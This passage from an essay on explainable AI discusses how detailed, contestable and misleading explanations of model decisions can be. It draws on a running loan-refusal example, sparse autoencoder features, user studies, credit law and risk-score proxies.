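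According to Buijsman, one explanation is deeper than another if its generalisation has more abstract variables, a broader scope or greater accuracy. This list is useful to designers partly because it shows the trade-offs between these qualities. A rule for all the bank's customers has a broader scope than a rule for one woman, but if it mentions only utilisation, it will be wrong about many customers.

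Franklin-Hall's worry also applies here. The explanation "The bank approves people whose financial behaviour is good" has a very abstract variable and a very broad scope, and it is perfectly accurate if "good" means whatever the bank approves. But an abstract variable helps a receiver only if she can tell its value without first looking at the output. She can find out what share of her credit limit she is using, but she would need to see the bank's decision to know whether her financial behaviour counts as "good".

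### Beliefs and goals

People mostly explain each other's decisions at a high level, in terms of beliefs and goals. For example, someone might say that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and she wanted to help him reform. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that explanations of AI decisions may often work the same way.

He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can apply the laws of physics to its parts, consider what it is designed for, or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For a chess computer, the third way is by far the easiest. We assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, rank its twenty or thirty legal moves from wisest to least wise, and expect one of the top four. Treating the computer as an agent also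 lets us judge a move afterwards, because it shows what the move was for.

Zerilli discusses explanations that help people assess whether a decision was justified. He argues that these explanations often need only be structured around beliefs and goals, or something similar, and track the system's behaviour. They need not be complete or describe how the system computed its output. He considers the internal workings of both humans and neural networks too complex to follow, yet we accept reasons from human officials.

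In the loan case, such an explanation might be "The system aims to avoid defaults, and it takes heavy card use as a sign that one is coming." This leaves out nearly all of the 214 features but still gives the applicant a reason she can dispute. It is useful mainly because it tracks what the model responded to. If the model had responded to her district instead, the sentence would be just as easy to understand but would misdirect her entirely.

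*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* objects to the whole approach. On one view it discusses, giving someone's reasons for a decision means showing the decision in a positive light from that person's perspective, which assumes they have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Black-box models don't meet that condition, so talking about their reasons could create false expectations and perhaps lead people to rely on the models too much. The paper favours causal explanations, which can be given at the same level of detail. "The system gives lower scores to people who use more of their credit limit" is as short as the version with aims and signs, and it doesn't attribute beliefs to the system.

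### When a simplification stops being acceptable

Coarse explanations usually leave things out, and some also contain falsehoods, which are harder to defend. LIME, a well-known method, explains a single decision by approximating the complicated model with a simple one. It makes many altered copies of the loan application, runs the original model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like the real application. Critics call this rationalisation because the formula works differently from the original model and sometimes gives a different answer.

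A good reply is that scientific models misdescribe their subjects too. Physicists treat gas molecules as points that don't attract each other. This idealisation is false, but it helps them understand why heating a gas in a sealed can makes it press harder on the walls. If a formula like LIME's is an idealised model of a neural network, its inaccuracy alone is no reason to reject it.

But physicists know where their idealisation fails, for example when a gas is about to condense. Similarly, a simplification in an explanation would be acceptable as long as its false parts don't change the answer to the receiver's question. In the invented bank's model, "Every 500 euros you repay raises your log-odds by 0.18" is exactly true for a customer with a limit of 5,000 euros. Suppose the bank adopts a new model that gives no further credit for utilisation below 0.3. The sentence still gives the right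 answer to the woman who owes 4,000 euros and wonders whether to repay 1,700. But it misleads a customer with the same limit who owes 1,500 euros and plans to clear the debt to improve her chances. The falsehood is the same for both women, so a designer can't judge a simplification without knowing who will use it and for what.

Another problem arises when researchers test one explanation and show people another. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) reports that developers of methods that discover concepts automatically have shown users a simple explanation but measured faithfulness with a more complex stand-in for the model. The methods could therefore score high on faithfulness even though the simple explanation didn't clearly lead to the model's output. An idealisation should get credit only for what the receiver could work out from it.

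### Features that split and features that absorb

Some tools set the level of detail automatically. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input) into patterns from a learned dictionary. Researchers also call these patterns "features", but "entries" is a safer word because it avoids confusion with input variables.

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, state the underlying problem as choosing the numbers αⱼ that make this as small as possible:

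½ ‖Σ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σ |αⱼ|

Here x is the thing to describe, each dⱼ is an entry in the dictionary, and αⱼ is how strongly that entry is active. The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second penalises activity so that most entries stay at zero and a person has only a few to look at. They apply this method to inputs such as pictures and note that it is conceptually equivalent to a sparse autoencoder if a program called an encoder computes the αⱼ.

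The size of a dictionary affects how fine its explanations are. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found an entry for base64, a code that writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. When they trained a larger dictionary on the same model, three entries replaced it, an effect called feature splitting. One responded to letters in such strings, another to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. Whether one entry or three is better depends on the question. One is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the model detected base64.

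Feature absorption is more misleading, because an entry looks general but has hidden exceptions. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described an entry that seemed to stand for "begins with S" but was inactive on the word "short", because a separate entry for "short" also encoded its first letter. Training can lead to this because the formula's penalty, which was meant to keep explanations short, can be lower when two entries are merged. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" and "is the word short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate entries incur a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single entry of length 1 pointing halfway between the two directions needs a strength of √2 and reproduces the activations equally well, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Unlike concept leakage, in which a named variable carries extra information, absorption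 leaves the named entry with too little.

Later work has reduced the problem, but researchers still have to choose a dictionary size. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, contain nested dictionaries of increasing size. The smaller ones must describe the activations on their own, so their general entries still have to cover specific cases. This reduced absorption but made the description somewhat less accurate. Around the same time, Patrick Leask and colleagues found that they could often break an entry in a large dictionary down into more general ones, such as "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and others. They saw no reason to think that any dictionary size gives the one correct set of units.

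Schnake and colleagues leave the choice to the designer, who picks a dictionary that people can inspect. They compared two for pictures of handwritten digits. One had 800 strokes learned from the pictures, and the other had about 10,000 small striped patches defined by a formula. The larger dictionary described the pictures less accurately, with an average squared error of 0.032 against 0.017, so a finer dictionary is evidently not always more accurate. But every patch comes with a known angle, size and position, unlike the learned strokes, so the less accurate dictionary may be easier to explain.

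### How many concepts people can use

In 2022, methods for explaining image classifiers drew on 112 to 1,197 concepts, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues. One of their examples explained the label "bedroom" with a weighted sum of 37 concepts, from +4.2 for a bed to −0.1 for a flower. To test how well people cope with such lists, they recruited 125 participants online and showed each of them 10 images. Three groups ticked the concepts they could see in each image, choosing from a list of 8, 16 or 32 depending on the group. A running score showed which of four labels the ticks favoured, and participants then guessed the model's label. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each label instead of concepts.

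| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct predictions of the label | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

In the concept groups, the researchers used the concepts each participant ticked to score the labels, and counted the top-scoring label as the prediction. They had chosen images for which perfect ticking would always give the right label, so the shortfall of about 35 percentage points came from people missing concepts that were present or ticking ones that were absent. Participants spent about 1.4 seconds on each concept when there were 32 and 2.2 seconds when there were 8. The longer lists took more time without improving the predictions, and even the short list was barely better than example pictures.

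When asked to trade simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues advised designers to stay below 32. This limit is uncertain because they tested nothing between 16 and 32 and had no participants tick concepts from a longer list. They also expected that developers looking for a fault might accept more complexity than these participants did.

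Later researchers have repeatedly faced the same tension. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that accounts for a model's decisions more completely than its rivals but whose explanations people can find difficult to understand. Dictionaries have meanwhile grown far beyond 1,197 entries. This need not conflict with the advice, which concerns how many concepts a person has to deal with at once, because an explanation can use six entries from a dictionary of 10,000.

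### Can people tell useful generality from error?

A coarse explanation can be a good sign. If a model recognises danger on a railway regardless of what the person on the track is doing, an explanation that leaves out the person's activity describes the model correctly. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people recognise this.

Müller's 33 participants looked at 60 pictures of people near railway tracks, each with a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". They said whether they agreed, and then saw five other pictures that supposedly showed what the AI had seen. They rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100, explained the rating and put a label on the five pictures. Müller used no AI and assembled all the material by hand so that she could control how the five pictures matched the first one. If the first picture showed someone walking on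 the tracks, the five might all show people on the tracks, whether walking, standing or doing something else.

| What the five pictures had in common with the first | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Same action and same relation to the tracks | 62.8 |
| Same relation, varied actions (a useful generalisation) | 54.8 |
| Same relation, one wrong action throughout (an error) | 56.6 |
| Same action, varied relation | 39.9 |
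| Only something superficial, such as red clothing | 31.9 |

Müller had expected the generalisation to do as well as the exact match and better than the error, but it did worse than the exact match, and its rating did not differ reliably from that of the error. Participants did notice when the pictures ignored where people stood, the most important factor for danger. Consistent with this, nearly 94% of their labels for generalisations mentioned the relation to the tracks, while 37% mentioned an action. Participants who complained about precision said the pictures matched too loosely, never too closely.

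The result is less clear than the table makes it look. Some of the generalisations varied something other than the action, such as whether the person was on a platform, which might reasonably seem relevant to danger. The action may be relevant too, since somebody sitting on the tracks will take longer to leave them.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, therefore added a feature irrelevant to danger, the background of the scene. This time 59 people rated 128 cases. Each case had five pictures that either shared or varied the person's distance from the tracks, the direction the person faced, the action and the background, and the cases covered every combination. If all five pictures share a background, the AI has apparently used that background and might fail in a new place. An instruction video warned participants that too much similarity raises this doubt.

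Participants gave higher ratings when the pictures kept the same distance (60.1, against 48.5 when it varied), direction (58.4 against 50.2) and action (57.4 against 51.2). For the background, the ratings were 55.0 when it stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that could easily be chance. Ideally, the varied backgrounds would have scored higher. Forty people rated the two less than 5 points apart, 14 preferred the same background and only 5 preferred variation, so the similar averages don't come from two opposed groups cancelling out.

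The ratings were least accurate where the AI performed worst. When the distance varied, so that the AI seemed to have missed the most important feature, people gave higher ratings if it had kept the background, even though relying on scenery instead of on where people are standing is a classic model failure. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered the easier question of which features matter for danger and ignored the rest.

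So people can tell which features matter, but these two experiments give little sign that they can tell useful generality from error, or notice when precision should worry them. The participants were not railway or AI experts, and their ratings of how well an AI did its job only indirectly measure what they understood. Still, a repeated background is easy to see. A real model might have a fault that is much harder to spot, such as pictures that all come from the countryside or from sunny days.

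### How specific a credit refusal must be

US law addresses how detailed the reasons for a refusal like the applicant's should be. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender turns them down, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement of reasons to name the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation adds a rough upper limit, stating that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. From an American lender, (C) would be too coarse, and (D) would exceed the rough limit by 210 reasons.

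The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if they then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In the second, from 2023, it said that lenders may not tick the nearest item on the checklist in the Bureau's sample form if that item isn't the real reason. If a lender cuts someone's credit because of what she buys and where, "purchasing history" is probably too broad, and the lender should tell her which purchases counted against her.

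The requirement to give specific reasons is in the Act itself, so only Congress can remove it. The circulars that interpret this requirement are guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw without changing the law. It withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025, so a lender or an applicant who wants to rely on a circular should first check its current status.

Even at their strictest, the rules require less than (F). The commentary lets a lender name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". By the same logic, "proportion of card balance to credit limit" could be a lawful reason. It has about the right level of detail, but the applicant would still have to guess how much she has to repay.

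## Explanations in concepts the receiver disputes (questionability)

An explanation is questionable if its receiver understands it but has reason to doubt or reject the concepts it relies on, or the step from them to the decision. For example, "length of residence" is easy to understand as a reason for denying credit, and it is about as specific as US law requires. But an applicant who moved last month because her landlord sold the building may deny that it shows anything about whether she repays her debts. An explanation can be questionable even if nobody ever questions it, because the receiver only needs to have a reason to.

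### Three objections

Answer (E) in the loan case is "Your neighbourhood stability score was low." Suppose for now that the bank calculates this score from how often people in the district move house, how many shops close there and how often residents switch phone companies. Once the applicant knows this, she can object in three ways.

| Objection | In the applicant's words | What would answer it |
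|---|---|---|
| The concept picks out nothing real | "You added up three unrelated numbers and gave the total a name." | Evidence that the three go together and indicate something further |
| The concept is real, but the variable doesn't measure it | "My district is stable. One student hostel empties every summer." | Evidence that the score agrees with other signs of stability |
| The variable measures the concept well, but it should not count | "I can't help it if my neighbours move." | An argument about what a bank may hold against people |

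The objection that a concept picks out nothing real is weaker when the concept is openly an index. Body mass index is only a person's weight divided by the square of her height, and doctors still find it useful. The applicant can object to the word "stability" because it suggests that her district has some quality beyond the three numbers. The objection is more serious when a whole system depends on such a quality. The nineteenth-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso thought he could recognise born criminals by their skulls and faces. A program could apply his criteria with perfect consistency, but better measurements would not help, because there is no such type of person.

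If someone objects that a factor should not count in a decision, more data can't answer the objection. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption in EU law that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Insurers knew their customers' sex, and young men had more expensive car accidents on average, but the judges held that the exemption conflicted with equal treatment.

### Re-arrest and reoffending

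Social scientists have a well-developed vocabulary for the objection about measurement, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies it to computer systems. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as how effective a teacher is or how likely a defendant is to reoffend. People have to infer constructs from things they can observe. Establishing construct validity means showing, in several ways, that the resulting measurements are meaningful and useful.

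The easiest check is face validity, or whether the measurements look plausible. Jacobs and Wallach call this a "sniff test" and treat it as necessary but not sufficient. Ratings of teachers based on their students' test scores may look plausible, since teaching quality and test scores are related, but still vary implausibly when someone repeats the measurement. COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending, draws on several criminological theories, so its scores would probably look plausible too.

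Courts can't observe reoffending, so developers of such programs commonly use re-arrest in its place. The two are related as follows:

a = r·d + (1 − r)·f

Here a is the share of people the police re-arrest and r is the share who reoffend. The chance of arrest is d for someone who reoffends and f for someone who doesn't. In two invented districts, 30% of released people reoffend and f is 0.02, but d is 0.6 in the heavily policed district and 0.2 in the other. The police then re-arrest 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 19.4% of released people in the first district and 7.4% in the second. A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly will rate people from the first district as more than two and a half times as risky, although people in both districts reoffend equally often.

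Comparing the model's predictions with later arrests would not reveal the problem, because the predictions would be right. Other parts of construct validity are more useful. Content validity concerns whether a measure captures all relevant aspects of the construct, and re-arrest leaves out every offence the police never solve. For convergent validity, a researcher could compare the scores with another measure, such as anonymous surveys in which people report their own offences. For discriminant validity, she could check whether the scores correlate with something they should not, such as the number of police patrols. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores. If the police respond by sending more patrols to the first district, and this raises d there to 0.8, the re-arrest rate goes up to 25.4% with no additional offences.

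Pointing out that re-arrest is a proxy isn't enough, though. If d and f were the same for everyone, re-arrest would understate how often people reoffend but would still rank them correctly, as long as offenders were more likely to be arrested than non-offenders. A defendant who objects to the measurement needs some reason to think that his chance of arrest differs from that of the people the model compares him with. There may be less room for such differences with murder, which the police solve far more often than burglary. The defendant also has to know that "risk of reoffending" meant risk of re-arrest, and an explanation that uses only the first phrase gives him no reason to ask.

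### The judge who did not object

Martens and colleagues imagine a judge who throws out a defendant's plea agreement. An AI model has predicted a low risk of reoffending, but the judge relies entirely on the explanation of that prediction, which lists the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record as the most important features.

Such a list can be true even when the features it omits together outweigh the ones it names. Suppose the average defendant's log-odds of reoffending are −1.4, a probability of about 20%. One defendant's employment adds 0.3, his lack of support 0.2 and his record 0.4, while twenty other features subtract 0.1 each. His log-odds are then −1.4 + 0.9 − 2.0 = −2.5, a probability of about 8%. The three listed features still have the largest individual contributions.

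Besides overlooking the prediction and mistaking causes of a score for reasons to be severe, the judge accepts three disputable concepts without question. "Community support" may be only a name for a few questionnaire answers. A criminal record partly reflects where the police patrol. Many people would say that a court should not hold unemployment against anyone. Martens and colleagues warn that people who trust automation too readily may follow a flawed output because its explanation does not conflict with their mental model. This judge presumably already believed that unemployed men with a record reoffend, so he found nothing in the list to object to. The defendant had much better reasons to object, but the explanation was addressed to the judge.

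*Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, an essay about its author's study of COMPAS, blames institutions more than psychology for judges' deference to the tool's scores. It argues that a judge who agrees with a high-risk score can defend herself by pointing to science, while one who departs from it has to justify herself and risks the blame. A phrase such as "prior arrests" then gives her a convenient rationale for agreeing. This would explain why a judge might leave a concept unchallenged even if she privately doubted it. The explanation only partly fits the imagined judge, who departed from a low score. Perhaps a judge can defend severity with anything in the file that supports it, whether a score or a list of features. The study is a conceptual analysis of one tool, so it doesn't measure how many judges reason this way.

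### Disagreement and authority

*Conceptual Misalignment in XAI* makes authority the central issue. Its argument is roughly this:

1. Most work on explainable AI assumes that explanation is about transparency, so that a better explanation is one that transfers more information.
2. In the harbour-monitoring case, the people involved had mismatched concepts.
3. These mismatches came from rival assumptions and claims to authority.
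4. Useful explanation therefore depends on "epistemic parity", which presumably means equal standing for what each side knows, and more transparency won't bring that about.

The preprint proposes to replace transparency with what it calls Domain Authority Negotiation, which treats explanation openly as a contest over whose knowledge counts.

The weak point is the step from mismatched concepts to conflicts of authority. Suppose a monitoring system in another harbour marks a ship as "suspicious" because it left the usual lane. A customs officer agrees with the system and a harbour pilot doesn't. The officer may take "suspicious" to mean "worth a look" while the pilot takes it to mean "probably smuggling", and a definition would end that disagreement. Or they may disagree about the facts, because the pilot knows the ship had to avoid a new sandbank. A depth chart would settle that, so more information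 would clearly help in this case.

But suppose the pilot and the officer agree on the meaning and on the sandbank, and still disagree about how far a ship may stray before the system raises an alarm. Needless inspections delay the pilot for hours but barely affect the officer, who is responsible for missed smugglers. No description of how the system works will settle who gets to set the limit. The preprint is right about such disputes, but we can identify them only after removing the other sources of disagreement. It would also help to check whether people's views change with their responsibilities. If pilots who transferred to customs soon wanted stricter alarms, that would be some evidence that authority and interest were behind the dispute, although the new job might also have taught them something about smuggling.

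Explanation can involve power even where nobody disputes a concept. In *'Let Me Explain'*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied experts in banking, biotechnology and recruitment who can't overrule an AI system's decisions but must present them to clients. They identified four ways of explaining: masking, showcasing, enhancing and calibrating. Whether experts kept their authority depended partly on whether clients recognised their expertise and on opportunities for learning. So an explanation can strengthen or weaken the explainer's standing. This supports the preprint's interest in power, but it doesn't show that disagreements about concepts are really about authority.

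### Making sense of a decision

People who reject the grounds for a decision may also struggle to come to terms with it. In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) use the term hermeneutic harm for the emotional and psychological pain of a prolonged inability to make sense of an event in one's life. It is a secondary harm, like the trauma that can follow a mugging. On their account, people make sense of an event by revising their understanding of what happened or their expectations until the two fit. The harm can occur even if the AI system works as intended.

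Better explanations can prevent some of it. In one example from Rebera and colleagues, a bank's AI system turns down a small-business owner, who asks why and receives a huge data file that she can't read. The bank's technical staff take her through it but can't tell her how particular parts of her application affected the decision. An explanation suited to her needs would help, although Rebera and colleagues note that current tools can only approximate what the most opaque models do.

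In a variant, the bank manager invites the owner to her office, explains the refusal using details of the application, answers every objection and suggests other forms of credit. The owner may then make sense of the refusal even if she disagrees with the criteria, and possibly even if she thinks them unfair. This is partly because the manager treats her with respect. Rebera and colleagues doubt that AI systems can meet all such expectations, and having people deliver every explanation would remove a main attraction of automation.

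Rebera and colleagues' most important case is a self-driving car that calculates that braking for a pedestrian on a crossing would cause a pile-up, and so hits the pedestrian. The victim may understand exactly why the car did this and still think that nobody should be subject to such a calculation. This is an extreme form of the objection that something should not count. More detail about the calculation can't remove the objection, so they hold that explanation can't fully prevent hermeneutic harm, even if researchers solve every problem of opacity.

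These examples are fictional, so they show that such harm is possible but are little evidence of how common it is. The business owner disputes the criteria but still makes sense of the refusal, so a questionable explanation need not cause hermeneutic harm. It would also be a mistake to judge explanations only by how well they prevent this harm. Rebera and colleagues say that an account's truth is secondary to making sense of an event, provided the account is coherent and fits what the person already believes. A bank could therefore spare an applicant this harm with a reassuring falsehood, and a courteous manager could talk her out of a justified complaint.

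### Whether questionability is a defect

On one view, people ask why because something puzzles them, and an explanation succeeds when it removes the puzzle, so a receiver who still disputes its concepts is evidently not satisfied. Martens and colleagues lean this way when they list conflict with the receiver's mental model as a defect of explanations, though they add the condition that the reason for the conflict is unclear. In their example, a credit officer is convinced that income is the only ground for rejecting an applicant. He gets SHAP values for 20 features, can't make sense of them and ignores the model, although its predictions would have improved the bank's lending.

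The opposing view is that an explanation should reveal whatever is disputable. Decisions rest on choices that people can reasonably reject, and the people affected are entitled to challenge those choices, which they can only do if they know about them. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* argues along these lines that courts should treat a system's outputs as contestable evidence rather than as verdicts. On this view, (E) may be the best answer the bank could give, because it reveals that the bank counted something about her neighbours.

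The credit officer doesn't help to decide between these views, because he is mistaken about income, and someone who values contestation need not value mistaken objections. We need a case in which one explanation settles the matter and a different one exposes it to dispute. Suppose again that the applicant missed the cut-off by 0.6, and that her neighbourhood score took 0.7 off her log-odds. An average neighbourhood score would then have got her the loan, just as a lower card balance would, so (E) and (F) both concern something that made the difference. After (F), she will probably start paying off her card, whereas (E) is more likely to make her complain.

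There seems to be a decisive reason not to judge explanations by whether they settle matters. By that standard, the bank should send (F) and leave out (E), but it could then hide the neighbourhood score behind (F), much as the lender in Asher and colleagues' example could hide an applicant's sex behind her income. The judge's case supports the same conclusion, since the list of features settled the matter for him immediately, and it would have been better if something in it had made him stop and think.

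The case for exposure, too, is weaker if the applicant can't appeal. (E) then gives her a grievance with no obvious remedy, and (F) alone might have served her better. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* concedes that transparency is meaningless for someone who has no power to act on it. But an applicant who can't appeal can still change banks or write to a regulator or a newspaper, so exposure is rarely completely useless. The bank could also send her both (E) and (F).

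An objection reveals a fault in the explanation if more accurate wording would answer it, and a fault in the decision if it would not. If the bank replaced "neighbourhood stability" with the three things it counts, the applicant could no longer object that there is no such thing as neighbourhood stability. She could still object that she can't help it if her neighbours move, and that objection would be easier to make. It is an objection to how the bank lends, and an explanation that leads her to raise it is useful to her. Objections to a measurement can be of either kind. "Risk of re-arrest" is a more accurate label than "risk of reoffending", but if the court still treats the number as a measure of how dangerous the defendant is, he has the same reason to object.

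## How a receiver draws false conclusions from a true explanation

An applicant who objects to her neighbourhood score, or who can't make sense of log-odds, knows that the explanation has not settled things for her. Explanation (F) tells her that she would have got the loan with a card balance of 1,500 euros. She understands this, accepts it and can act on it, so she may not feel that anything is unresolved. But if she concludes that paying down her card will get her any loan, she is making an unsupported inference and is wrong, although everything the bank told her was true.

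### From a gap to a belief

(F) compares the refusal with a case in which her card balance is lower and everything else is the same, including the size of the loan, her income and the bank's cut-off. The letter doesn't mention these conditions, which does no harm as long as she only wants to know how she could have got that loan. A year later she needs a loan twice as large to buy a car. (F) doesn't cover this case, but she probably doesn't notice. Instead she relies on the familiar concept of a creditworthy person, whom banks trust with loans in general, and thinks paying down her card will make her one.

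Suppose the bank's model also counts the size of the loan, and doubling it lowers her log-odds by 0.5. Reducing her balance to 1,500 euros raises them by 0.9, so doing both raises them by only 0.4. She originally missed the cut-off by 0.6, so the bank turns her down again.

This applicant has understood every word in the explanation, unlike the one who thought "neighbourhood stability" was about burglaries. She lacks the concept of a comparison in which everything else stays fixed. The letter doesn't mention that concept, so nothing in it prompts her to ask.

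### What people fill the gap with

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* offers an account of where the missing parts come from. People tend to understand non-human things by analogy with human behaviour, and in 1944 the psychologists Heider and Simmel found that they do so even with simple moving shapes. When people explain behaviour, they use a few everyday concepts, which the paper illustrates with a self-driving car that hits a wall:

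- An internal representation is how the actor sees the world. The car took a sign to mean 50 km/h and represented the rule that it should keep to the limit.
- Representation causes are the things in the world that produced this view. The sign actually showed 20 km/h, but debris covered the camera.
- External causes affect the outcome without affecting the actor's view. A bump that the car couldn't detect threw it off the road.
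- A contrast case shows what would have happened otherwise. With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly.

Philosophers call the ability to represent the world "intentionality", which is broader than having intentions in the everyday sense.

Common types of explanation supply some of these parts and leave the receiver to guess the rest. A concept-based explanation might report that "whiskers" influenced a model's verdict that the cat in a picture is a carnivore. People will assume that the model responded to the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers. If so, they will be surprised when it gives the same verdict on other pictures with similar grass. Another method shows a picture from the training data that influenced the verdict, such as one of a tiger. The viewer has to guess whether the model relied on the stripes, the fact that both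 animals are cats, or something else.

(F) gives a contrast case and one cause, the card balance. It omits what a high balance indicates in the model, so the applicant may assume the model follows a loan officer's reasoning. It also omits causes outside the model. The bank's managers could raise the cut-off next year, and a balance of 1,500 euros might then no longer be enough for approval.

The paper considers an explanation successful if it gives the receiver a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations of the system don't contradict. Faithfulness helps with this but is not strictly necessary. A contradiction is not a failure if the receiver can revise her beliefs and try again, which is why the paper favours interactive explanations. It leaves open how long people must search for contradictions before they call an explanation successful, and suggests that society or regulators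 should decide.

This criterion suits a developer, who can run a thousand cases in an afternoon. The applicant sees one decision and perhaps another a year later. If she never applies again, nothing will contradict her belief that paying down a card gets people any loan, and (F) will seem to have succeeded. It would be better to count the contradictions she would meet if she saw all the cases that matter to her. The paper's examples are also hypothetical, so they show how people could go wrong but not how often they do.

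### Causes read as reasons

*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (*Minds and Machines*, 2025) argues that explanation tools do not provide reasons, although people read their output as reasons. The difference affects what a receiver can infer. If a man shuts a window because he is cold, he would probably also welcome a jumper, since his reason reveals a concern that other things could address. We can't make a similar inference if a gust of wind shuts the window.

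An applicant who takes (F) as the bank's reason may suppose that the bank worried she was overstretched. She might then send a letter from her employer promising her a raise. The letter could well persuade a loan officer with that worry, but the model has no input for it, so her score would stay the same.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes causal attribution, which identifies the chain of causes behind a decision, from social attribution, which ascribes beliefs and aims to whoever made it. For example, a user who notices that a translation system consistently gives "doctor" a masculine form may conclude that the system believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs.

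Jacovi and Goldberg examined text classifiers with two parts. A selector highlights some of the words in a text, and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful explanations because the predictor provably received no other input. A reader will assume that the meaning of the highlighted words determined the classification. But the selector could classify the text itself and encode the result in its choice of words, for instance by highlighting words near the beginning for one class and near the end for the other. They call this a Trojan explanation.

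To see whether such a code was possible, they trained another program to guess a model's verdict from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews it scored 69% for one model, compared with 50% for random guessing. For some other models and tasks it did hardly better than chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the model itself used the positions. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, such as reviewers writing more when they complain than when they praise.

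In another of their examples, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" and then highlight only "disappointed". The explanation that the predictor received only "disappointed" would be true, but a reader would accept that word as a good reason and never suspect that the mention of Iran had played a part.

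### Faith in numbers

People can also draw conclusions from the mere form of an explanation. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared 96 students on an AI course with 53 online workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots used the same algorithm and made the same moves, but commented on them differently. One gave reasons in everyday language, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers. These were Q-values, the algorithm's estimates of how good each available move was, but participants didn't know this or which number belonged to which move.

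Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, without ties. The robot that gave reasons ranked best overall. The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it more intelligent. The online workers preferred the announcing robot to the one with numbers on every quality except intelligence, where they showed no clear preference. One online worker wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

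The students had faith in numbers for different reasons. They took the numbers as a sign of logical thinking and believed they could use them to find faults, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant. The numbers were Q-values, which show which move the algorithm rates highest but not why.

All three robots used the same algorithm, so participants had no grounds for ranking one as more intelligent than another. The ban on ties forced them to do so, but their comments suggest that many believed their rankings. The students were not entirely wrong. A few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number, and someone who knows this could learn something from a long record of Q-values. But most students trusted the numbers before they knew what they were. The two groups probably differed in more than their knowledge of AI, so the study can't show that training caused the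 difference. Its results do cast doubt on the idea that technical training protects people from this mistake. Answer (D), the table of 214 contributions, might also impress some applicants who don't know what its numbers mean, much as people accept an empty reason at a photocopier.

### What an explanation does not specify

Ehsan and colleagues recorded people's impressions of the robots, but not what they inferred from particular explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested such inferences with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw explanations of a model that rated people's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). For about half of the participants, the model was a logistic regression, and for the rest it was a decision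 tree. Both are simple models whose workings are fully visible, so the researchers could be certain that the explanations were faithful.

Everyone saw four kinds of explanation, each with two statements to judge as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one statement but not the other, for which the right answer was "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled |
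|---|---|
| Map of how the verdict changes with two measurements | 85% |
| Bar chart of each measurement's importance to the whole model | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The complete model | 50% |

Participants did best with counterfactuals on the statements that the explanations left open, but only 39% answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" 1.9 times in eight questions, although it was the right answer to four. They were also overconfident. With the bar chart and the complete model, those who wrongly thought they could infer the answer were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't.

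In one counterfactual, participants read that someone with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30 would have been at low risk. They tended to infer that these two measurements mattered most, which doesn't follow. In the loan case, suppose an old missed payment lowered the applicant's log-odds by 1.5, more than the 0.9 from her card utilisation. (F) would still be true, but she could easily conclude that her card was the main problem.

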